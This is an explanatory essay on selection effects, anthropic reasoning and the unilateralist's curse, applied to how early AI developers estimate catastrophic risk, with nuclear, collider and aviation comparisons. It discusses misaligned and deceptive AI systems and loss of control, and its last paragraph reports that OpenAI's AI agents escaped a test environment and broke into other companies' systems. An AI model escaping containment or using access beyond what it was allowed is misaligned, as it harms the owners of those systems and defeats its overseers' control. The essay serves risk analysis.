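# Selection effects and estimates of catastrophic risk for early AI developers

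## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the process that produced some data favoured certain cases over others. Estimates of how dangerous it is to build very capable AI may suffer from several selection effects at once: only a few developers have done the work, those developers chose to do it, and whoever judges their record has to be alive to read it. The need for a living judge brings in anthropic reasoning, which is inference from one's own existence or position as an observer. (The word has no connection here with the company Anthropic.)

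Take a laboratory that was among the first five in the world to train a system of some very high level of capability. No catastrophe has followed, where a catastrophe is an event with mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. Its staff now want to put a number on the risk of their next model. They have test results and engineers' opinions, and they also know two plain facts about their own position: they are early, and nothing terrible has happened yet. It is not obvious whether either fact is evidence about the danger. People argue from them in at least four directions:

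- Early actors face more danger than later ones, because nobody has any experience for them to learn from.
- Survivors underestimate danger, because the worst outcomes leave nobody behind to count them. (The usual name for this bias is the "anthropic shadow".)
- Being early suggests that few will follow. If a thousand laboratories were going to build such systems, it would be odd to find oneself in the first five.
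- Those who go first are the overconfident ones. When any of several actors can take a step alone, the one with the most favourable error in judgement tends to take it, a problem with the name "unilateralist's curse".

The inference from being early to having few followers is an instance of the well-known doomsday argument. The physicist Garisto (2020) writes in *How to Select Observers* that living very early in the life of a world is improbable if that world will hold a great many people, so one should raise one's probability that the world is short-lived. He adds that whether this is right depends on the assumptions. The claims about missing experience and overconfidence need only ordinary statistics.

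### The likelihood ratio

One test applies to all four claims. Take the evidence, ask how probable it would be if the risk were high, ask how probable it would be if the risk were low, and divide the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes, give the rule that connects it to belief:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

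Suppose the laboratory's staff are 10% confident that their work is high-risk and 90% confident that it is low-risk, which gives odds of 1:9. They then learn something that is twice as likely under high risk as under low risk, say 60% against 30%. This doubles the odds to 2:9, which is a probability of 2/(2+9), or about 18%. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so 6% against 3% would have given the same result. A ratio of 1 would have left them at 10%, and a ratio of one half would have given odds of 1:18, or about 5%.

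A large likelihood ratio does not by itself make a hypothesis likely. In one of Orloff and Bloom's examples, a disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test catches 99% of cases but wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50, but the patient has only about a 20% chance of being ill because the starting odds were low.

Evidence can fit a hypothesis without supporting it. Orloff and Bloom imagine a crime scene where two people left blood, one of type O (60% of the population) and one of type AB (1%). Oliver, a suspect, has type O. If Oliver was there, the other person must have had type AB, which has a probability of 0.01. If two strangers were there, the probability of one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The first probability is 0.83 times the second, so the blood is weak evidence that Oliver was somewhere else, even though some of it matches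 his type. In the same way, a record without catastrophe fits both "the work is safe" and "the work is dangerous and we have been lucky". The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the record is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent under each hypothesis. Two independent facts with a ratio of 2 each would take the staff from odds of 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. One fact described twice should count only once, which would leave them at 18%.

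### Early in what, and who is early

"Early" can mean several things that come apart in practice.

- Early in the order of developers: few others built a comparable system before this one did.
- Early in the number of trials: few systems of this power have run at all, or not for long. A laboratory that arrived fifth may by now have run more trials than the four ahead of it put together.
- Early in human history: the people doing the work live near the beginning of all the human lives there will ever be. The two-hundredth laboratory, founded decades from now, would still be early in this sense if humanity lasts a million years.

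An early actor is one of the first developers to build a technology of a given power, before others have experience with it. The term describes a developer's place in the order of developers, so an early actor can still have a long record of trials. The term has almost nothing to do with when in history the developer's staff live.

The term "actor" is equally ambiguous. It could mean a laboratory, which can fail while the rest of the world watches and learns from the failure. It could mean an employee, who chose the job and can ask why, of all the people who will ever live, they came to work there. It could mean an AI system that acts without step-by-step human instruction, though whether such a system is also an observer is an open question. Or it could mean humanity as a whole, which could face an extinction-level catastrophe, meaning one that nobody would survive to observe. "We have survived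 so far" is different evidence depending on which actor "we" refers to, and there is no reason to expect the same likelihood ratio for all of them.

### A net with large holes, and an observer who might not have existed

Calculating the likelihood ratio correctly requires knowing how the evidence was obtained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens his book *Anthropic Bias* with a fishing example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. In the version in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* (Bostrom, 2002), someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If the net cannot hold small fish, the catch would look the same whether or not the pond had any, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the net took fish at random and half the fish in the pond were small, the probability of catching a hundred large ones would be one half to the hundredth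 power, so the same catch would be strong evidence that fewer than half are small.

Most philosophers accept that one should update on everything one knows, including how the evidence was gathered, as Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*. They disagree about how to do this.

This is ordinary selection, and it is common. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg says its causes include both honest accidents and deliberate choices, such as the choice to end a trial when the conclusion looks good. Bostrom gives an example from finance of survivorship bias, the error of treating surviving cases as typical of all the cases that began. The best long-run data on shares come from the American and British exchanges, because wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out some of the others. An investor who looks only at those two exchanges will overestimate how safe shares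 were. The investor can reduce this error by finding the fragmentary records of the exchanges that closed.

Observers can't search for the missing cases when those cases would have left no observers. Bostrom argues that the emergence of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that it arises easily on similar planets. However rare the planets that produce intelligent life are, anyone asking the question will live on one or trace their origin to one. He imagines a telepathic survey of every intelligent species in the cosmos. All of them would report that life evolved on their planet, so the survey would provide no evidence about how easily that happens. This is an observation selection effect, a selection effect that arises because evidence can exist only where an observer exists to gather it.

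The example needs two qualifications. First, our existence is uninformative only if life would have arisen somewhere on both hypotheses. It does count against a theory on which the whole cosmos would probably have stayed lifeless. Second, some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, hold that we should be explaining why life arose on *this* planet, which would be more probable if life arises easily. Bostrom thinks they have misread the problem.

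For the laboratory, the type of selection effect depends on the size of the imagined catastrophe. An accident that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses, so its absence from the record would need an ordinary cause, such as secrecy. An extinction-level accident would leave no record and nobody to read one. Bostrom separates the two types by asking whether modeling a case requires a theory of observation selection effects. He applies this test to a story from Francis Bacon, in which a man looks at a temple painting of sailors who made vows and escaped shipwreck, and asks where the ones who drowned after their vows are painted. The story involves ordinary selection, since people on shore could have noticed that the sailors never came home.

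### One coin toss and two rules

Observation selection effects involve self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) distinguishes beliefs about one's own place in the world from beliefs about what the world is like. David Lewis illustrates the difference with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, researchers could know that five laboratories have trained such a system without knowing that theirs was the third. Learning that it was the third would give them self-locating evidence.

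There are two rival rules for how an observer should use such evidence, and both are easiest to see in a toy case. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up. You wake in one of them. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Then the lights come on and you see that you are in room 1, so you are the first person. How confident should you be now?

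Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in a set called your reference class, here the people the machine created. When you wake, you learn only that you are a person in a dark room. Everyone in the class would find the same whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If you then see that you are in room 1, the odds of heads to tails rise to 10:1, because you were certain to be in that room on heads and had a one in ten chance of being there on tails. The probability of heads is now 10/11.

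The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Ten people are in your situation if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so on waking you favour tails by 10:1. Learning your room number then favours heads by a factor of ten, which brings you back to even odds.

| | Probability of heads on waking | Probability of heads after learning you are first |
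|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 10/11 (about 91%) |
| SIA | 1/11 (about 9%) | 1/2 |

So the rules agree on how much the room number is worth and disagree on whether waking up was worth anything.

A third answer, 1/2 both times because the coin was fair and nobody has seen it, is incoherent. Bostrom (2002) shows this with a smaller version of the case in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Finding yourself in room 4 would have made you certain of tails, so learning that you are not in room 4 must lower your confidence in tails. If you start at 1/2 for heads, you must therefore end above 1/2, and to end at 1/2 you must have started below it. Bostrom rejects SIA and takes the SSA answer as a working assumption, which he revises later in the book.

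His case for SSA starts from a dungeon with one prisoner in each cell, where ninety cells are painted blue on the outside and ten are painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if every prisoner bets that way, 90% of them win. He extends the idea across time with an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in a much later one. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the date should bet on the later century. The extension matters for developers because they do not all build in the same year.

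The blog post *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* argues for SIA by comparing two people you might be, the one in the heads world and any one of the ten in the tails world. If nobody else existed, you would be equally likely to be either, and adding more people shouldn't make one more likely than the other. So there are eleven equally likely candidates, ten on tails and one on heads. Joe Carlsmith prefers SIA, but he begins *SIA > SSA, part 1* with what he considers one of the worst cases for it. If tails creates a million people instead of ten, SIA puts heads at about one in a million before anybody has looked at the coin.

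Garisto thinks much of the dispute comes from not specifying how the observer was selected. For example, a prisoner might see the number 2 on his door in a prison with one block of two cells and another of six. If he is equally likely to be any of the eight prisoners, the probability that he is in the small block is 1/2, since each block has exactly one cell with that number. If instead someone picked a block at random and then a prisoner inside it, the probability is 3/4. Garisto thinks SIA's extra weight for larger populations is right in the first case but wrong in the second.

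Another difficulty with SSA is that its answers depend on who belongs to the reference class. Suppose the coin toss is changed so that tails creates one human and nine chimpanzees, and you can see that you are human. If chimpanzees count, you had a one-in-ten chance of being human given tails, so the probability of heads is 10/11. If they don't count, it is 1/2. Bostrom excludes rocks, which cannot bet or be wrong, and lists borderline cases, including people who have never heard of the set-up and superintelligent computers. If the nine chimpanzees were replaced with AI systems, the answer would again be 10/11 or 1/2, depending on whether AI systems belong to the reference class.

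SIA gives 1/2 in the chimpanzee case however one classifies chimpanzees, because it counts only observers in your own situation. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay objected that this also requires a judgement, since someone has to decide whether a brain in a jar receiving the same signals as you, or a computer program, is in your situation.

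## How risk differs between the first developer and later ones

The order in which laboratories build a technology can change the danger each one faces. The first has no earlier outcomes to learn from, while the tenth can learn from what happened to the previous nine. How useful those outcomes are depends mostly on whether the laboratories all share one risk or each face a separate one.

### Ten developers and a 5% risk

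Suppose ten developers build systems of the same power, one after another, and each system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends the sequence. The 5% figure could be true in two different ways.

The risk could be common to all ten developers. In that case, some unknown fact makes either all of their systems fatal or none of them, with a 5% chance that all are fatal. If the first developer's system turns out to be safe, so are the other nine. The total risk across all ten is therefore 5%, all of which comes from the first developer.

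The risks could also be independent, with each of ten developers having a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%. The tenth developer, if the sequence gets that far, faces the same 5% risk as the first.

Suppose nobody knows which model is right, and everyone gives each a probability of one half. The first developer faces a 5% risk under either model, so its survival doesn't favor either one, and each keeps a probability of one half. The second developer then faces no risk under the shared model and 5% under the independent model, which averages to 2.5%. If it survives too, that is slight evidence for the shared model, because its survival was certain under that model and 95% likely under the independent one. The probability of the independent model drops to 0.95/1.95, or about 49%, and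 the third developer faces a risk of about 2.4%.

| | First | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Independent risks | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Even credence in the two | 5% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23% |

(Each developer's figure assumes that everyone before it survived.)

Nearly all of the fall in the bottom row comes from the first survival. The next eight lower the figure only from 2.5% to 2.0%, because a run of survivals would also be likely if the risks were independent and small.

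The bottom row also does not show that experience made the work safer, since the total would still be 23% if all ten developers switched on their systems on the same morning. The first developer's survival is evidence that the second is probably in less danger than it feared, but it does not change the danger. Experience lowers the total only if somebody acts on it. If each success let the next developer cut an independent risk by a tenth, say by copying a method that worked, the total over ten developers would fall from 40% to about 28%. Developers would learn even more from a failure that left survivors, since under the shared model the other nine would know to stop.

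### Are separate projects separate draws?

People who work on AI governance have argued about which of these models fits. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar considered whether Western countries should merge their projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). They thought the answer was very unclear, but their best guess was that a merger would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

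A commenter on the post said that it had missed an important argument. Each project draws a ball from an urn of possible AI systems, some of which are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance that somebody draws a misaligned system. This is the independent row of the table. The commenter claimed only that the draws are "somewhat" independent, and concluded that if each carried a risk of, say, 5%, people should make as few draws as they have to.

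The argument also assumes that one project that goes badly does more harm than successful projects can repair. The commenter argued that destroying humanity, or taking control from it, is easier than protecting it, so getting an aligned system three months before someone else gets a misaligned one would not help much. Davidson and Hadshar disagreed in the replies. More projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and a single laboratory could change the situation for everyone by sharing a solution that works on more powerful systems, or by showing experimentally that standard training produces AI that seeks power. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable work to their competitors, but estimated a 75% chance that sharing a solution, if it happened, would meaningfully change catastrophic risk, and a 30% chance that the experimental evidence would.

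One of the replies compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it, and guessed that the five would be safer. It's worth putting numbers on this. Give each project an independent 40% chance of success:

- With one project, the chance of a good outcome is 40%.
- With five projects, if one failure ruins everything, it is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%.
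- With five projects, if one success rescues everything, it is 1 minus 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 92%.

The two sides can agree about every project's chance of success and still reach opposite conclusions. Their dispute about the number of draws matters only to the extent that the draws are independent. If the projects fully share the risk, the answer is 40% however many projects there are and whichever side is right about rescues.

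Nobody in the exchange measured how independent the laboratories' risks are, and this probably varies by hazard. If a training method that every laboratory uses tends to produce deceptive systems, the laboratories share that hazard. Model theft is closer to independent, because laboratories differ in how well they guard their computers. In the commenter's example, a thief with a 33% chance of success against each of three projects has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A laboratory that points to its predecessors' survival should therefore say which hazard it has in mind. If five competitors trained similar models without disaster, that is decent evidence about the training method but almost none about the laboratory's own security.

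### Igniting the atmosphere

The first nuclear test is one of the clearest historical examples of a risk shared by the first developer and later ones, because the laws of physics are the same for every bomb. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount how Edward Teller alarmed his colleagues at Berkeley in 1942 by suggesting that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the matter with the physicist Arthur Compton, and according to Compton's memoir, they concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

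When the Trinity test took place in July 1945, the physicists lacked the most relevant data, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They did have a theoretical argument, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out in a classified report the following year. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if the hot air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation. Air is transparent to the X-rays that carry the energy away, so the losses are large. The report divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. It stayed above 1, even on pessimistic assumptions about fusion, but it shrank as the temperature rose.

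In a published interview, the writer Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had set a limit of three in a million on the risk the physicists would take, and that the calculated chance came out slightly below it. The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any calculation could have produced such a figure, and points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the physicists' report contains nothing resembling a probability of catastrophe. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

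I would put most weight on a different part of the report, which acknowledges that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than those it analysed, and that its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

 Any real danger lay in the chance that the analysis was wrong, and a calculation cannot easily put a number on its own mistakes.

Trinity showed that a twenty-kiloton bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so a second country testing one in air faced no ignition risk. The test gave less assurance about bigger bombs. According to the 1946 report, weapons much larger than those then under consideration might reach the dangerous temperatures. People also began to worry about water. When the Navy was planning its tests, Bethe (1946) wrote a public article on the subject, noting that many thoughtful scientists had raised the possibility of a chain reaction in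 the sea.

Wiescher and Langanke describe how the fear of igniting the air lasted through the test programme. Fission bombs ten times as powerful as Trinity reduced the estimated safety margin, and hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates, without directly telling the experimenters why they were needed. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a fifty-megaton bomb, 2,500 times the size of Trinity, and the air did not ignite. Surviving the first test provided only a small part of the reassurance about large bombs, and most of it came from measurements and further tests over the next sixteen years.

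### Cosmic rays as earlier trials

Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had a source of evidence about safety that the Manhattan Project lacked. In 1999 they were preparing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues argued that established physics ruled out this and other scenarios. They also pointed to similar collisions in nature, where cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) summarises the reasoning, these collisions mimic those in accelerators, so the Moon's survival is evidence that accelerators are safe.

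If the argument works, the collider was a very late trial in a very long series, even though no human had built one like it. But it works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at enormous speed, and a strangelet made that way might break up before it came to rest, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be moving slowly. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent described several reasons the empirical bounds might not apply to these hypothetical particles. He noted that Dar and colleagues had used the observed rate of supernovae instead of the Moon for this kind of reason.

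The bounds depended heavily on such assumptions. Busza and colleagues' revised upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe over ten years of running ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Dar and colleagues' main bound was 2 in 100 million, but it rose a hundredfold if the strangelet took up to a billion years to consume the Earth, because a slow disaster leaves fewer visible traces in the sky. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates of the true risk, which could be zero.

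Kent thought the physicists had been far too easily reassured. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means an expected loss of 120 lives, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means an expected loss of 60,000. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the review, its authors removed such language and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They still maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough on their own. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

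In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom object to bounds that rest on the Earth's own survival. They use a different method to put the risk of catastrophe from particle accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Their figure relies on the Brookhaven claim that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would.

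The Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions is evidence that similar collisions in particle accelerators are safe. A laboratory training a very capable AI system has no comparable natural record. The nearest substitutes are smaller models and other laboratories' models, which also may not resemble the new system closely enough to show whether it is safe.

### What experience did for flying

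Aviation has good data on how risk falls over a long series of trials. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT counted deaths on commercial flights around the world. Passengers faced a risk of one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to Fortune (2025). Flying was therefore about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977, and the risk has roughly halved every decade, according to MIT News.

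Experience is only one possible explanation of this trend over time. Barnett told MIT News, in an interview about an earlier paper, that he was not offering a causal account. Technology clearly contributed. The fourth generation of airliners, which began with the A320 in 1988, has software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of flight. In *Accident Rates*, Airbus credits this software with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91% compared with the third generation. Airbus has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the record covers more than 293 million flights and includes no fatal accident of this type in the last decade.

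Later users do not automatically benefit from what earlier ones learned. Barnett found that flying in higher-risk countries was roughly as safe as it had been in the safest countries 40 to 50 years before, even though the knowledge of how to fly more safely already existed. It also takes many flights to see a trend. Air accidents killed 12 people in 2017 and 473 in 2018. In 2025 the accident rate improved to 1.32 per million flights while deaths rose to 394, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Ten developers who each try something once will be too few to show a trend.

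The comparison with AI is weakest on learning from crashes, which is what aviation did best. Each crash left wreckage and, usually, people with the time and authority to work out what had gone wrong. The airlines' trade body still worries that slow investigations will hold back improvements. AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, but not from a hazard that first appears as an extinction-level catastrophe. After a permanent loss of control, the lesson might come too late to use. For those hazards, developers would have to rely on near misses and theory.

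### When a survivor's lesson does not transfer

Airliners also do much the same job as they did in the 1960s, at about the same speed. AI systems become more capable with each generation, so a later developer often does something earlier ones never tried, which can reverse the advantage of going later.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes fatal at some level of capability on a scale from 1 to 10, with each level equally likely to be the threshold. The first developer builds at level 1 and faces a risk of 5%. If the first survives, a second developer who also builds at level 1 faces no risk. But if the second builds at level 2, its risk is 5/95, or about 5.3%, because the first developer's survival ruled out only level 1. If every developer goes one level higher than the last, the risk keeps rising, and the tenth faces 5/55, or about 9%. The total risk across all ten developers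 is 50%. A developer who jumped from level 1 to level 5 would face a risk of 20/95, or about 21%.

All ten developers share one unknown fact here, as in the first row of the table, yet the first developer is the safest. Its success shows only that developers who stay at or below its level are safe. The nuclear tests had this structure, so Trinity's success did not show that the hydrogen bomb would be safe. The model leaves out improvements in safety methods between levels. Before applying it to AI, one would mainly want to know whether those methods improve faster than capability adds danger.

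Later systems also have more developers. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thinks this is particularly likely if the safe version is considerably harder to build. With enough developers, the total risk can be high even if each developer's risk is low. If a thousand developers each ran an independent risk of 0.1%, fifty times lower than in the original example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

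A laboratory's lead lasts until others catch up, either by building their own systems or by downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. Suppose a dangerous flaw appears only after six months of use. If the others are a year behind, they can learn about the flaw before they have a comparable system. If they are three months behind, they will already have been running comparable systems for three months by the time anyone notices it.

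Publishing a model's parameters also changes which risks its users share. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same built-in flaws, so a year of uneventful use by one group gives the rest some reassurance. But each group can remove safeguards or connect the model to different tools, and the first group's experience is little evidence of what will happen when another group makes such changes. The developer can't recall the copies, so a flaw found late remains in every copy that people keep.

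## Whether those who build first are those who underestimate the danger

So far each developer's risk has been a known number. Real developers have to estimate it, and their estimates influence whether they build. The first to build may therefore be the ones whose estimates are too low.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases them. In a real case they cite, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the 1850s. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants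 destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Five laboratories and one bad project

Suppose five laboratories can each build a system whose true value to the world is −1. Each laboratory estimates that value with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. Each laboratory cares only about the common good and builds if its estimate is above zero.

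A laboratory will build only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that at least one builds is 58%. That chance would be 50% with four laboratories and 82% with ten.

No laboratory in this example is selfish or biased, and the average of the five estimates is a good guide to the truth. But the laboratory with the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. Economists call the same problem at auctions the winner's curse: the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and tends to pay too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everybody else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

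If the project were good, with a true value of +1, somebody would almost certainly build it, which is the right result. The problem reverses when any one actor can block a step, because the most pessimistic actor then decides and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes are examples of this.

### Correcting for being first

A laboratory that knows only that its estimate was the highest of five should subtract about 1.16 from it. Usually it also has some idea of how valuable such projects tend to be, and it may know that the others have looked at the same project and declined.

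Careful bidders handle this by asking what the item would be worth if they turned out to have won it, and bidding no more than that. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, write the equivalent rule for unilateral action as

P(value | win) = P(win | value) × P(value) / P(win)

where "win" means that the actor's decision settles the matter, because everybody else would hold back.

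For example, suppose projects of this type have values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a laboratory's estimate is +0.5. Its errors are as large as the real differences between projects, so it should halve the estimate to +0.25, and on that basis it would build. But its decision makes a difference only if the other four laboratories' estimates are all below zero. Four negative estimates are much more likely if the project is bad, and taking them into account lowers the expected value to about −0.67, so the laboratory should not build.

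This calculation assumes that the other four would build on any positive estimate. If they are also cautious, their holding back is weaker evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a group whose members all follow the same rule. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a general flaw of collective action, since actors who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from it.

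The correction also shrinks if the laboratories make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.5, the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by 0.82 on average, and the chance that somebody builds the bad project falls from 58% to 41%. If the correlation is 0.9, the average excess is 0.37. If all five errors are identical, a laboratory learns nothing about its own error from going first. But there is still a 16% chance that all five are wrong together, and they can't discover this by comparing their estimates.

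AI laboratories hire from the same small pool, read the same papers and train similar models, so their errors in estimating risk probably overlap a lot. A laboratory that builds first therefore has reason to correct its estimate only modestly for being first. But it can't tell from its position relative to other laboratories whether the whole field is too optimistic.

### Deciding together

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in these situations should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The actor could share evidence with the others until they agree, privately correct its estimate as above, or let the group decide even when it still thinks the group is wrong. The following table applies some of these methods to the five laboratories, assuming their errors are independent.

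| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each builds if its own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One laboratory, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of the five estimates | 1% | 99% |

Even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides helps a great deal. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide, which removes the bias because height is unrelated to optimism. Pooling the estimates works best, and an actor that relies on the pooled figure doesn't need to correct for being first. But pooling requires everyone to report honestly, and the five laboratories may not do so because they are competitors.

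Researchers have held back voluntarily before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

A vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. Suppose fifty organisations could have developed the ability to build the system, but forty-five chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the remaining five would probably be unanimous, and it would leave out nearly all the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues raise this difficulty and leave it open. It seems serious for AI, since a vote among the leading laboratories would exclude any organisation that chose not to become one.

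The main objection to the principle is that much of what people now regard as progress began with somebody who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and quotes the original paper's concession that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those officials would have stopped him.

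"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures. It also suggests that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed the amount of it back towards the right level. If so, whether conformity would help depends on how strongly other forces discourage acting alone. An AI laboratory can earn billions by going first, so it is hard to argue that it is discouraged too much.

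### Do AI laboratories fit the model?

In the model, the actors want what is best for the world and disagree only about whether the project will achieve it. If this were true of AI laboratories, the leading ones would probably think the danger was small.

Several founders of AI companies have said that the danger is serious. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects their statements. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%.

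These statements don't rule out the curse. Each laboratory's decision depends on its estimate of the project's overall value, so a founder could believe there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and still think the other 80% makes the project worthwhile. That founder might be badly wrong about the risk, the benefits, or both. Founders who state large risks have at least noticed the danger, but they could still be the most optimistic of those who considered building.

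A better test of why a laboratory builds is whether it would want everyone to slow down. A laboratory that builds because its rivals will build anyway may well want a general slowdown, while one that builds because it thinks the project is good for the world has no reason to ask for one.

An open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), provides some evidence on whether early developers underestimate the danger. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control the systems, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei signed, as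 did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Shantanu Jain, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible even if this is bad for humanity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

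*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told CNN they agreed that a slowdown might be needed. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

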